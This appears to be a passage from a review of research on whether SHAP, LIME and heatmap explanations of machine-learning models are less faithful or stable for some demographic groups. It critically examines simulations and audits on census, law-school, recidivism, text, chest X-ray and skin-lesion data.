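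Other researchers have given one group a different rule for the outcome instead of different correlations. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) simulated data in which one feature had a very large effect on the outcome for older Hispanic people, who made up about 13 per cent of the population. The researchers trained a random forest and searched for subgroups whose average SHAP attributions stood out. The search identified that feature, along with age and Hispanic identity, and the best subgroup it found contained 64 per cent of the people affected. The attributions differed between groups because the data did, so the difference was a correct finding.

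In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a change in one group can alter the explanation of a prediction for someone in another. They simulated three groups of patients, with 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C. At first the outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for everyone. They then changed the rule to X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂ for group C only, and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A.

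SHAP's explanation for this patient still changed. The attribution of X₁ increased, and the attribution of X₂ went from positive to negative. The results were similar when the researchers programmed the rules directly instead of training a network. A programmed model follows those rules exactly, so imperfect training can't be the main cause. The LIME simulation doesn't separate the effects of the explanation method from training errors in this way.

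Gajewski and colleagues regard the change as a flaw in SHAP. At least part of the change may be correct, because SHAP explains each score relative to the average score, and changing the rule for 5,000 of 11,000 patients will generally change that average. The result is still unhelpful to a doctor who wants to know how the model responds to a particular patient's measurements. Small groups are especially vulnerable to this problem because most of the average comes from other people.

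LIME's explanation changed less than SHAP's. With the package's default settings, this difference may depend on the number of features. The default kernel width is about 1.06 for two features and 2.37 for ten, so LIME is considerably more local in this simulation than it would be for most loan applications.

In a second simulation, by contrast, LIME did worse than SHAP. The model was |X₁ + X₂| and ignored a third feature. Near the kink where X₁ + X₂ = 0, LIME gave the ignored feature a substantial share of the credit, while SHAP gave it almost none. Sampling noise may be the reason. The slopes on the two sides of the kink cancel out, so LIME's coefficients for the two features the model uses should be close to zero, and noise in the third coefficient can look large beside them.

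SHAP's sensitivity to changes in the population can also help detect those changes. In simulations in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a classifier detected a shift in several features more easily from SHAP attributions than from the features or the model's predictions.

### How far LIME's samples are from real data

The theory of LIME's errors assumes that its artificial samples differ from real cases. Rahnama and Boström tested this assumption in 2019 for text and images. For text, they trained a model to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and ran LIME on 717 test posts. LIME makes its text samples by deleting random words from each post. The researchers used a statistical test to check whether these samples came from the same distribution as the most similar real posts in the training data.

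When the test compared two samples with two real posts, it found a difference for 57 per cent of the test posts. With 20 or more, it found one for every post. The model's scores for the samples also differed from its scores for the real posts in 72 per cent of cases with 20 samples and in nearly all cases with 100. For photographs, the test used random training images of the same predicted class as the comparison and found both differences in all 188 cases.

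These rates establish that the samples differ from real data, but they are a poor measure of how much, because any statistical test detects smaller differences when it has more samples. Rahnama and Boström also report a divergence score that rises steeply with the number of samples, but most of this rise comes from the way the score is calculated. For photographs, the score was 6.56 with 50 samples and 65.32 with 500, an almost exactly proportional increase.

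They measured fidelity as 1/(1 + |f − g|), where f is the model's score for the case and g is the surrogate's. A perfect match gives 1, and scores one point apart give 0.5. They judged LIME's fidelity to be poor, especially for photographs, and in some cases it was lower where the divergence was greater. Since the divergence score depends on the number of samples, this correlation is weak evidence that unrealistic samples caused the poor fit. The study has no demographic groups, so it can't show whether LIME's samples are less realistic for some people than for others.

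### Attributions that follow the brightness of the picture

Clark and colleagues ran a similar test for image explanations, controlling whether a feature was useful to the network. They collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped distinguish the two. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none.

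The networks trained on the first set used the watermark as a clue. Their accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer linked to the animal. Networks trained on the second set lost no accuracy when the researchers tested them on pictures in which the watermark was a clue. A good explanation method should therefore have given the watermark more weight in the first networks than in the second.

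The five methods that Clark and colleagues tried, including a version of SHAP for neural networks called Gradient SHAP, barely made this distinction. In pictures with a watermark, the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution, whichever set the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in that area's attribution. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training or had appeared equally on cats and dogs explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

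Some of the attribution to uninformative watermarks may still be faithful to the network. The networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 when half the pictures had one, so watermarks disturbed their predictions. The researchers point out that networks trained on the second set may also have detected the watermark and subtracted its effect on the image of the animal underneath. Neither possibility explains why the explanations were nearly the same for a network that relied heavily on the watermark as a clue and one that didn't.

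Another test suggests that brightness is a cause. The researchers reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present, whereas before it had given more. Gradient SHAP multiplies a gradient by the difference between a pixel's value and a reference value, much as Grad-CAM multiplies a gradient by an activation, so large numbers can produce large attributions.

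In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues brightened or darkened entire pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods attributed more importance to lightness in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. If pictures of one demographic group were darker on average, such methods could produce different explanations for that group even if the network had learned nothing different about it. The experiment did not use pictures of people or test Grad-CAM, so this remains a prediction.

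### Rounding people's ages

Patel tested a change that a data engineer might make without considering its effect on explanations. A random forest predicted incomes from the Adult records. Patel sorted ages into three, five or ten bins and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the unchanged forest. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29.2 years old. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of the 120 people studied, and the forest's overall accuracy hardly changed.

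The explanations changed more than the predictions. Patel first reran each method on unchanged data to measure how much its attributions varied by chance. Across the six versions of the binning, the median change in SHAP's attribution for age was 2.4 to 59 times this variation. Depending on the version, 45 to 94 per cent of people had an unusually large change in this attribution but kept the same predicted class. The ranking of features stayed almost the same, and the three most important features typically didn't change.

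For SHAP, this is not necessarily an error, because the forest received different inputs. Patel proves that SHAP gives exactly the same explanation for the forest with rounded ages as for the original forest when the person's age and the ages in the background data are rounded.

LIME's attribution for age moved beyond its usual variation in only two of the six versions, both with three bins. In the clearest case, it moved by 3.2 times that variation. The surrogate's median fit stayed between 54.3 and 54.5 per cent throughout, so someone monitoring only LIME's reported fit would have missed the change. Similarly, a stable fit for two groups doesn't guarantee that their attributions are equally reliable.

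Patel did not compare demographic groups, but binning can easily affect them unequally. The three equal bins change a 17-year-old's age by 12 years and a 29-year-old's hardly at all. The model's inputs, and probably its explanations, would therefore change more for a group with many teenagers than for a group with many people in their late twenties.

### From possible causes to actual frequency

A simulation can show that a cause is sufficient to produce a gap. In the LIME experiment, only one coefficient in one group's rule changed between moderate and strong concept shift, and the network's gap rose from 3.70 to 27.63 points. An audit of real records can't provide this evidence, because nobody can rerun the same population with a different rule.

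The size of a simulated gap depends on the researchers' design choices. They used a rule that reverses between groups, an L that almost reveals group membership, and a network flexible enough to learn both rules. The 27.63-point gap would matter much more if one in three lenders had data like this than if one in a thousand did, and the simulation does not show how common such data is. The census gaps of 1.3 to 8.3 points were measured on real data, but they come from a single dataset, and the researchers could not attribute them to one cause.

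## Audits of real records and text

Two research teams published the first systematic audits of explanations on real data in 2022. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often explanations reproduce a model's decisions. Dai and colleagues used several measures, including whether explanations identify the right features. Both teams found differences between demographic groups, but their results conflict on whether SHAP or LIME is more affected. Later audits, of text and with new measures, have not resolved this conflict.

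### How often LIME reproduces the model's decisions

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on four datasets to predict whether people in the Adult census data earned over $50,000, whether law students passed the bar exam, whether intensive-care patients died, and whether criminal defendants reoffended. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network without the protected attribute. They then ran LIME on a held-out tenth of the records and let its surrogate use all the features. The table shows the gaps in how often the surrogate agreed with the model, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

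| Records | Groups | Model | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | five racial groups | linear | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| | | neural | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Adult | two sexes | linear | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| | | neural | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Intensive care | two sexes | linear | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| | | neural | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | two racial groups | linear | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| | | neural | 0.9 | 2.4 |

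The gaps are small for the linear models, as the theory predicts. For the neural networks, two are large and two are small enough that chance could explain much of them. The intensive-care test set has about 2,100 patients. Even if LIME agreed with the model for 95 per cent of men and 95 per cent of women, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.8 percentage points in a test set of that size.

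Balagopalan and colleagues report that most of the gaps are significantly greater than zero. For the gaps between groups, this is weak evidence of a real difference, because those gaps are absolute differences, which chance alone makes positive. With the test the researchers used, five positive results in five runs give a p-value of 0.03.

The law-school figure of 21.4 points is the most striking in the audit, but the law-school results depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model. About 95 per cent of the students passed the exam, so the researchers repeated the records of students who failed until both outcomes were equally common. When they trained the network on the original mix instead, the mean gap between groups fell from 12.2 to 2.9 points, while for the linear model it rose from 1.5 to 4.6. The test set of about 2,040 students covers five racial groups, so the result for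 the smallest group may be based on few people.

The Adult gap is more robust. Its standard deviation across the runs was only 2.0 points, and the gap was still 19.1 points when the researchers trained the network on equal numbers of men and women.

Balagopalan and colleagues don't say which sex got the worse LIME explanations, but the ratio of the two gaps shows it, as with Mhasawade and colleagues' census results. The ratio equals the better-served group's share of the data. For the Adult network it is about a third (6.9/20.6), which is women's share, so LIME was again less faithful for men. For the recidivism network it is about 0.4, so the larger racial group got the worse explanations there too.

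The researchers do name the worst-served group for global surrogates, in which one simple model approximates the original for everyone. Across 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate, the worst-served group was the majority in seven and the minority in six. In the other three, all from the law-school data, it was neither the largest group nor the smallest.

### Disagreements and average errors

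A gap in agreement can arise even when LIME's errors are the same size for both groups. Suppose the cutoff for a positive decision is 0.5 and LIME's score is 0.1 too low for everyone. LIME's decision then differs from the model's only for people whom the model scores between 0.5 and 0.6. If a larger share of men than women are in that range, LIME will disagree with the model more often about men.

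Two other measures suggest that something like this happened in the Adult data. LIME's average error differed between men and women by only 0.8 points, while agreement differed by 20.6 points. LIME also ranked people in nearly the right order. Balagopalan and colleagues measured ranking by the chance that LIME gives a higher score to a random person whom the model classes as a high earner than to a random person whom it doesn't, and this chance differed between men and women by 3.0 points.

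The average error matters because of the theorem on unequal treatment. The proof writes each LIME score as the model's score plus an error, and averages both sides within each group. Subtracting one group's averages from the other's gives

$$\bar E_1-\bar E_0=(\bar B_1-\bar B_0)+(\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0)$$

where Ē is the average LIME score in each group, B̄ the model's average score and ε̄ the average error. LIME therefore changed the difference between men's and women's average scores by 0.8 points. For the other three neural networks, the change was between 1.1 and 3.8 points. An auditor who used LIME's average scores to check these models for unequal treatment would have come fairly close to the right answer.

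The theorem also holds for yes-or-no decisions, with errors now meaning wrong decisions. In the example where every LIME score is 0.1 too low, the gap in average scores is exactly right, but the gap in decisions is too small because more men than women are accepted by the model but rejected on their LIME scores.

### Why SHAP had no gaps

SHAP reproduced every decision, so its gaps between groups were zero on all four datasets. This was guaranteed because SHAP's attributions always add up to the model's score, even when they are assigned to the wrong features. The zeros therefore can't show whether correlated features make SHAP worse for some groups.

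A LIME surrogate can also match the model closely without giving a useful explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues varied how widely LIME spreads its samples. At the widest settings, the other samples were so far from the person's record that LIME gave them almost no weight, and the surrogate fitted little except that record. Agreement with the model rose to nearly 100 per cent, although a surrogate fitted to one record can't show how any feature affects the model's score.

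SHAP did have gaps when the researchers left features out of the explanations. For the intensive-care network, which has 49 input features, the gaps generally grew for both SHAP and LIME as the explanations got shorter. The pattern was similar on the Adult data. People usually prefer short explanations, and LIME shows at most ten features by default, so Balagopalan and colleagues think their main figures understate the gaps in practice.

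These gaps can arise even when the attributions are correct. If a model relies on eight features for one group and four for another, a list of five correct attributions fully explains the second group's scores but only partly explains the first group's. A more accurate version of SHAP wouldn't remove this gap, which still matters because readers get a less complete explanation for the first group.

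### What a gap might do to decisions

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated the harm that unequal explanations could do. In the simulation, an admissions officer sees a model's prediction of whether a law school applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation, and decides whether to admit the applicant. The researchers assumed the following probabilities that the officer decides correctly.

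| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for faithful explanations come from an earlier experiment in which people judged beer reviews with the help of LIME. The researchers chose the figures for unfaithful explanations themselves, reasoning that such explanations could make people doubt a correct prediction but could also alert them to a wrong one.

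In the simulation, average fidelity stayed at 85 per cent while the fidelity gap between men and women widened. The gap in the officer's accuracy widened too, but the assumptions make this effect small. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the officer makes the right decision in 91.4 per cent of cases with faithful explanations and 88.9 per cent with unfaithful ones. At the widest gap, fidelity is 70 per cent for one sex and 100 per cent for the other, and the officer's accuracy differs between them by about 0.8 percentage points.

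The researchers estimate that such a gap would lead to over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year. However, average fidelity doesn't change in the simulation, so if the two groups are about the same size and the model is equally accurate for both, the extra errors for one sex would roughly match the errors avoided for the other.

The result also depends on the two figures the researchers chose. If unfaithful explanations did no harm when the model was right, the group with worse explanations would get slightly better decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and that only studies with real users could confirm the effect.

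### 162 comparisons

Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on three datasets. They compared men with women in records of German borrowers and of school students, and compared racial groups in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. For each dataset, they explained the predictions of a logistic regression and a neural network.

The researchers measured fidelity, stability, sparsity and consistency, meaning whether a method gives the same explanation when it runs again on the same person. They measured fidelity in two ways. One compared the explanation with the model's true coefficients, which works only for linear models. The other was the test that adds noise to features outside the explanation's top five. In total, there were 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure. For each combination, they split the data at random five times and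 compared the five averages for one group with the five for the other.

Thirty combinations, or 18.5 per cent, showed a significant difference. If there were no real differences, about 5 would be expected to do so by chance. This is lower than the 8 or so implied by the usual 5 per cent level, because comparing five results with five allows only certain p-values. Ten results can be divided into two sets of five in 252 ways, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, when all the results for one group are higher than all those for the other. The next possible values are 0.016, 0.032 and 0.056, so a threshold of 0.05 has the same effect as one of 0.032.

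Sixteen of the results had the lowest possible p-value, where chance would produce one or two. Some of the differences are therefore almost certainly real, at least in these datasets. (The researchers count 30 p-values below 0.05, but the published values include a 31st, a sparsity result for SHAP.)

It is much harder to say which of the 30 findings are real. The Bonferroni correction, a strict safeguard against false findings, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/162, or 0.0003. No result could have passed, because even complete separation of the groups in all five runs gives a p-value of 0.008. Roughly 26 of the 30 would pass the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which allows about a tenth of the findings that pass to be false.

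The results also depend on one another. Any two of the random training sets share about four fifths of their records, so an oddity in the dataset can appear in all five runs. Some methods are also nearly the same. For the linear models, two gradient-based methods had identical p-values in every fidelity test.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. LIME's explanations were less consistent for one sex than for the other on the German linear model (p = 0.016), but Dai and colleagues note that the explanations hardly varied between runs for either sex.

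### When a correct explanation fails the test

At least two of the fidelity findings, those for the two gradient methods on the German linear model, are probably not due to bad explanations. These methods rank features by how quickly the score changes with each one. For a logistic regression, this rate is the feature's coefficient multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the person's score. The multiplier is the same for all of a person's features, so both methods rank the features correctly for everyone. Accordingly, the comparison with the true coefficients showed no difference between men and women (p = 1.0), but the noise test showed one for both methods (p = 0.032).

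The multiplier p(1 − p), where p is the score, may also explain why groups differ on the noise test. If noise changes the weighted sum inside the logistic formula by a small amount δ, the score changes by p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ for someone with a score of 0.5 but only 0.09δ for someone with a score of 0.9. A group with more scores near 0.5 will therefore do worse on the test, even if its explanations are perfect.

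Comparing explanations with the true coefficients creates a different problem for SHAP. In a linear model, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the person's value and the average. If an applicant has an average income, SHAP correctly gives income an attribution of zero, even if income has the largest coefficient. The comparison counts this as a failure to find an important feature, so SHAP will appear less faithful for whichever group has more people near the average on the important features.

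Both fidelity measures can therefore show a gap between groups even when the explanations contain no errors. The gap can come from how the model's scores are distributed in the noise test, and from the fact that SHAP values and coefficients measure different things in the comparison with coefficients. Comparing SHAP with exact Shapley values for the same model and background data would avoid both problems.

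### Why the two audits rank SHAP and LIME differently

In the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, SHAP had no gaps between groups and LIME had large ones. Dai and colleagues found significant differences in 29.6 per cent of their tests of SHAP and 11.1 per cent of their tests of LIME. The results differ mainly because the audits measured different things. Counting how often an explanation's decision matches the model's favours SHAP, which always matches if it uses all the features, while LIME's surrogate has to approximate the model.

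LIME looks more consistent across groups than SHAP when audits compare which features are most important. LIME's default kernel is so wide that its coefficients are close to averages over the whole population, so people in different groups get similar rankings. SHAP's rankings depend on how far each person is from the average, as does the number of features whose attributions exceed the sparsity threshold. Groups with different averages can therefore easily differ on both measures under SHAP, even if the model applies the same rule to everyone. LIME's similar rankings aren't necessarily better, because they can hide real differences in how the model treats people far from the average.

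The percentages also come from only 27 tests per method. Differences between groups appeared in eight of the tests for SHAP and three for LIME. If both methods were equally prone to such differences, and the tests were independent, a gap this large would appear about one time in six.

The audits' results are more consistent on how the type of model matters. Dai and colleagues found wider gaps in fidelity for neural networks than for linear models. On three of their four datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues also found clearly wider gaps for neural networks in LIME's agreement with the model. This fits the theory, although the noise test may exaggerate the contrast because a neural network's scores can change more sharply than a linear model's.

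Balagopalan and colleagues also noticed that the gaps were largest where the model was least fair, which is true if fairness means equal accuracy. If it means equal rates of positive predictions, the recidivism network was the least fair of the four, with a difference of 22 points between racial groups, yet LIME's gap was only 2.4 points. A model can therefore be unfair by this measure and still be explained about equally well for each group.

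### Explanations of text

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended the audits to text. They used SHAP, LIME and four gradient methods to explain the predictions of five language models, the largest with 355 million parameters. Each method gives an attribution to every word or part of a word. They compared explanations of sentences about men with those of sentences about women, using seven measures of quality. One of these, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's score falls when the words that an explanation marks as important are deleted.

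Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and run, 72.4 per cent showed a significant difference. In 54.8 per cent, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a small effect. These larger differences appeared in 59 per cent of SHAP combinations and 57 per cent of LIME combinations, so this audit gives no reason to prefer either method.

The overall rate is about four times as high as in Dai and colleagues' audit, partly because Dhaini and colleagues' statistical test was more sensitive. They could detect much smaller differences because they compared individual sentences, with about 320 per gender in each test on their main dataset, while Dai and colleagues compared five averages with five others.

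The main dataset, GECO, also makes differences in explanations between genders hard to interpret. It consists of pairs of sentences that are identical except for words such as "she" and "he", and the model has to identify the gender. Because gender is the class label, a difference between genders could just as well be a difference between classes.

A model could learn to detect female words and predict "male" whenever there are none. It would be equally accurate for both genders, but its prediction would change only when a female word such as "she" was deleted, not when "he" was. Explanations of male sentences would score badly on comprehensiveness whichever words they marked, because no deletion could lower the model's score for "male".

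Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on GECO alone to rule out biases from earlier training. More than 80 per cent of the runs still showed significant differences, and the researchers conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the disparities. They may be right, but the models could still be the cause, because a model can learn a one-sided rule even from perfectly balanced data. The researchers also observe that, for a given model, different methods often had better faithfulness scores for the same gender. They take this as a sign that the model influences the direction of the difference more than the method does.

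In two other datasets, the model does not predict gender. In one, it predicted whether a sentence expressed a common stereotype. The other was COMPAS, with each defendant's record written as a line of text. Two of the faithfulness measures partly mask each word in proportion to its attribution instead of deleting it. They showed significant differences in over 95 per cent of runs on GECO, but in fewer than 40 per cent on COMPAS and 20 per cent on the stereotype dataset. The measures that delete words still showed differences in 63 per cent of runs on COMPAS and 71.5 per cent on the stereotype dataset.

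The researchers added the gentler measures because deleting words produces broken sentences unlike any the model was trained on. The large drop in those measures suggests that much of the disparity on GECO came from the task. It doesn't explain why deletion kept producing differences on the other datasets, where the effect of broken text on the model's output may also have differed by gender.

The largest model, RoBERTa-large, showed fewer differences on COMPAS, and Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less prone to them. According to their appendix, however, this model identified all of the negative cases and none of the positive ones. It apparently gave every defendant a negative prediction, so the comparison offers little evidence about the effect of model size.

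### Measuring whether explanations are equally stable

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, focus on stability. Their measure, Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity, first averages a person's SHAP and LIME attributions. It then adds noise to some of the person's features, replaces others with a baseline such as the average, and calculates the explanation again. The attributions change by some total amount Δ, averaged over many such alterations. The person's stability is

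$$S=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

and GESD is the difference between the groups' average stability. If the attributions change by a total of 0.25 for every woman and 0.11 for every man, stability is 0.8 for women and 0.9 for men, and GESD is 0.1. For three or more groups, Popoola and Sheppard use the variance of the group averages instead. The two versions aren't on the same scale, because the variance of 0.8 and 0.9 is only 0.0025.

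GESD values for four training methods on four datasets of borrowers, students and defendants ranged from 0.002 to 0.07. On the defendant data, SHAP, LIME and the average of the two were also tested separately for a difference in stability between groups, using a logistic regression and a neural network trained with fairness methods. The table shows the p-values.

| Explanation | Logistic regression | Neural network |
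|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Average of both | 0.27 | 0.002 |

Only LIME differed significantly between groups when the researchers tested the methods separately. Dai and colleagues had found that, in their neural network for COMPAS, stability differed significantly between groups for SHAP (p = 0.008) but not for LIME (p = 0.31). The studies altered the inputs in different ways and used different models, so neither result shows which method is generally more stable across groups.

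Popoola and Sheppard recommend averaging SHAP and LIME results because the average can reveal a difference between groups that SHAP alone would miss, as it did for the neural network. But for the logistic regression, averaging hid a difference that LIME showed on its own. An auditor would learn more by reporting the two methods separately.

GESD also doesn't measure whether explanations are correct. A method that gave everyone the same meaningless attributions would be perfectly stable, so its GESD would be zero. A high GESD doesn't prove that the method is flawed, either. GESD uses small alterations that should hardly change the model's score, but the model's slopes can change even when its score doesn't, and a faithful explanation would then change too.

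### Explanations as evidence about the model

Other researchers use explanations to look for bias in the model, which works only if the explanations are reliable for each group. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict high incomes from the Adult data and from 2023 census surveys in California and Louisiana. They used both LIME and SHAP to show how much the models relied on sex. The table compares the results for people the models predicted to have high incomes.

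| Data | Men's rate of high-income predictions minus women's | Men's average attribution for sex minus women's, LIME | The same, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.5 points | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California | 10.8 points | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana | 25.6 points | 0.216 | 0.194 |

SHAP and LIME both showed the greatest reliance on sex in Louisiana, where the predictions were also the most unequal. But for the Adult data, LIME's figure was nine times SHAP's, so anyone who saw only the SHAP result might conclude that sex hardly mattered to that model.

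Part of this disagreement arises because the methods define attribution differently. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to every man's score. LIME compares being male with being female, so it gives men +0.10 and women −0.10, a difference of 0.20. SHAP compares each person with the average, so its difference between men and women is always 0.10. LIME's difference is therefore twice SHAP's for such a model. This can't account for the factor of nine in the Adult data, where the features are strongly related and the model is more complex.

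An audit's result also depends on how the auditor combines the explanations. When Papanikou and colleagues averaged LIME's attributions in the Adult data, sex clearly counted in favour of men and against women. Averaging the absolute values instead made sex look about equally important for both, which hid the direction of the bias.

They also retrained the models without sex as an input. In Louisiana, the gap in predictions fell by about half, from 25.6 to 12.9 points. In the Adult data it fell only from 16.5 to 15.2, and SHAP attributions to marital status and family relationship, which are strongly correlated with sex, increased. In this case the explanations helped locate likely proxies, although the gap alone was enough to show that removing sex hadn't solved the problem.

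Papanikou and colleagues checked the quality of the explanations on 500 people from the Adult dataset. They replaced features with their averages, starting with those that each method ranked highest, and the model's scores fell faster than when they replaced features in random order. This is evidence that the rankings contain real information about the model. But they pooled men and women, so the check can't show whether the rankings were equally good for both. This omission is significant because, in Balagopalan and colleagues' audit of the same dataset, LIME matched the neural network's decisions much less often for men than for women.

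*Explainability for fair machine learning*, a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues, also uses explanations to study a model's bias. According to Dai and colleagues, it extends SHAP to explain unfairness already observed in a model. Papanikou and colleagues say it divides the gap in outcomes between groups into contributions from each feature and proposes a way to make the model fairer. Neither description mentions comparing explanation quality between groups, so the paper is not evidence that some groups get worse explanations than others.

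## Heatmaps compared across sex, skin tone and ethnicity

Studies that compare heatmaps between demographic groups often only show a few examples and describe them. Three studies also made calculations across many images. They covered men's and women's chest X-rays, skin lesions on different skin tones, and faces from four ethnic groups.

If heatmaps differ measurably between groups, the network may be using different parts of the image for each group, or the heatmaps may contain errors.

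### Men's and women's chest X-rays

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, studied pneumonia detection using a public collection of 26,684 X-rays. They set aside 1,000 for testing, with 250 showing pneumonia and 250 not for each sex, so men and women had the same rate of disease. They trained the same type of network five times from different random starting points, then averaged the five scores and heatmaps for each X-ray.

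They had other networks outline the lungs, and a doctor checked the outlines. They then calculated how much of each heatmap's total heat fell inside the lungs. Each heatmap explained the answer the network had given, so for a patient classed as healthy it showed the evidence for "healthy".

| Network's answer | Heat inside lungs, men | Heat inside lungs, women | Difference in points (95% interval) |
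|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 64.7% | 60.8% | 3.9 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| Pneumonia, correct | 61.8% | 58.3% | 3.5 (−1.2 to 8.2) |
| No pneumonia, correct | 71.5% | 68.1% | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.1) |
| Pneumonia, wrong | 48.9% | 42.0% | 6.9 (−1.6 to 15.3) |
| No pneumonia, wrong | 62.8% | 60.6% | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |

The overall difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is in the same direction for all four outcomes, but the interval excludes zero only for patients correctly classed as healthy. The difference is largest, and least certain, for false alarms (55 men and 73 women).

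The network was also less accurate for women. It scored a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 88.2 per cent of the time for men and 83.7 per cent for women. False alarms had the least heat inside the lungs for both sexes, so women's higher number of false alarms must account for some of the overall gap. But it doesn't account for much. If the network had been right and wrong about men as often as it was about women, the men's figure would have been only about 0.8 points lower. (This is approximate, because the averages for the four outcomes don't quite reproduce the overall figures in the study.)

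Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can't explain the gap either, because this network uses global average pooling, so averaging loses nothing. Rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum should also matter little, because the study measured shares of the total heat. However, several layers follow the pooling, so the heat in a cell may not equal that cell's contribution to the score.

### Other possible reasons for the gap

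Anatomy is an obvious possible explanation for the gap of about four points that Haupt and colleagues found between men and women, because their measure doesn't adjust for lung size. If the lungs filled 40 per cent of the average man's X-ray and 36 per cent of the average woman's, a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would produce a four-point gap. The heatmaps also have only 8 by 8 cells for the whole X-ray, so heat near the edge of a lung spills over its outline, which affects small lungs more than large ones.

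Pneumonia may have looked different in women and men even though it was equally common in both. If it was fainter or covered a smaller area in women, their heatmaps could differ as a result. The collection includes boxes that experts drew around the signs of pneumonia, but Haupt and colleagues used them only to illustrate examples. Measuring the heat inside the boxes would have helped to check this possibility for patients with pneumonia. Differences in how the disease looked can't fully explain the gap, though, because it was clearest among people who didn't have pneumonia.

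The way hospitals take X-rays can also affect heatmap comparisons. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a 2026 collection of chest X-rays, compared images taken from the front of the patient with those taken from the back. A network's accuracy differed by 0.03 between the two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The heart looks larger in X-rays taken from the front, so if one sex had them more often, the heatmaps could differ between the sexes even if the network ignored sex.

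The heatmaps may also be right, and the network may have relied more on areas outside the lungs in women. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that networks trained only to detect disease also learn information about a patient's age, race and sex. They froze each network's learned features and trained a new final layer to predict these attributes from them. Networks that contained more of this information tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82.

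Yang and colleagues point out that a network may contain such information without using it. But many diseases in their data were more common in some groups than in others, so using sex or age could help a network predict them. Some clues to a patient's sex, such as breast tissue and body outline, lie at least partly outside the lungs. If a network used those clues, heat in these areas would accurately indicate that it was relying on a bad shortcut.

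Haupt and colleagues warn that the percentages don't show how much of the decision came from inside the lungs, because Grad-CAM often highlights ribs and image borders even if the useful evidence is in the lungs. They list breast shadows, soft tissue and body build as possible causes, but didn't test them.

### One lesion on different skin tones

Researchers can rule out differences in anatomy and disease by editing the picture. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) kept each skin lesion as it was and replaced the skin around it with artificial skin in six tones from the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify skin from very light to very dark. Popoola and Sheppard recommend that auditors do something similar by explaining the same person's case twice, changing only the protected attribute.

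Attia and Mukherjee trained a network to recognise melanoma using a public dataset of mostly light-skinned patients. They tested it on 150 lesions in all six skin tones, and the network's answer changed in 19.8 per cent of cases. The probability it gave for melanoma varied across the tones by 0.25 on average.

They also compared Grad-CAM++ heatmaps of 120 lesions before and after giving the lesions a dark background. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently. The average similarity between the two heatmaps was 0.72, where 1 means identical. The network's answers also changed with the background, so at least some of the change in the heatmaps probably reflects a real change in what the network used.

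It is hard to say how much. In another part of the study, Attia and Mukherjee added imperceptible noise to 3,000 training images and compared the heatmaps before and after. The average similarity was 0.758, hardly higher than after the change in skin tone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the noise test used ordinary Grad-CAM and different images, but they suggest that these heatmaps can change a lot even when skin tone doesn't. A useful control would be to replace light skin with artificial skin of the same tone and see how much the heatmaps change.

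After the researchers retrained the network on pictures with altered backgrounds, its answers changed in only 5.4 per cent of cases, and the heatmap similarity rose to 0.842. This supports the idea that the earlier heatmaps partly reflected the network's use of the background.

The researchers located the lesions automatically, and the areas they found matched doctors' outlines only moderately well, with an average overlap of 42 per cent of the combined area. The new "skin" added in editing may have covered part of the lesion in some pictures.

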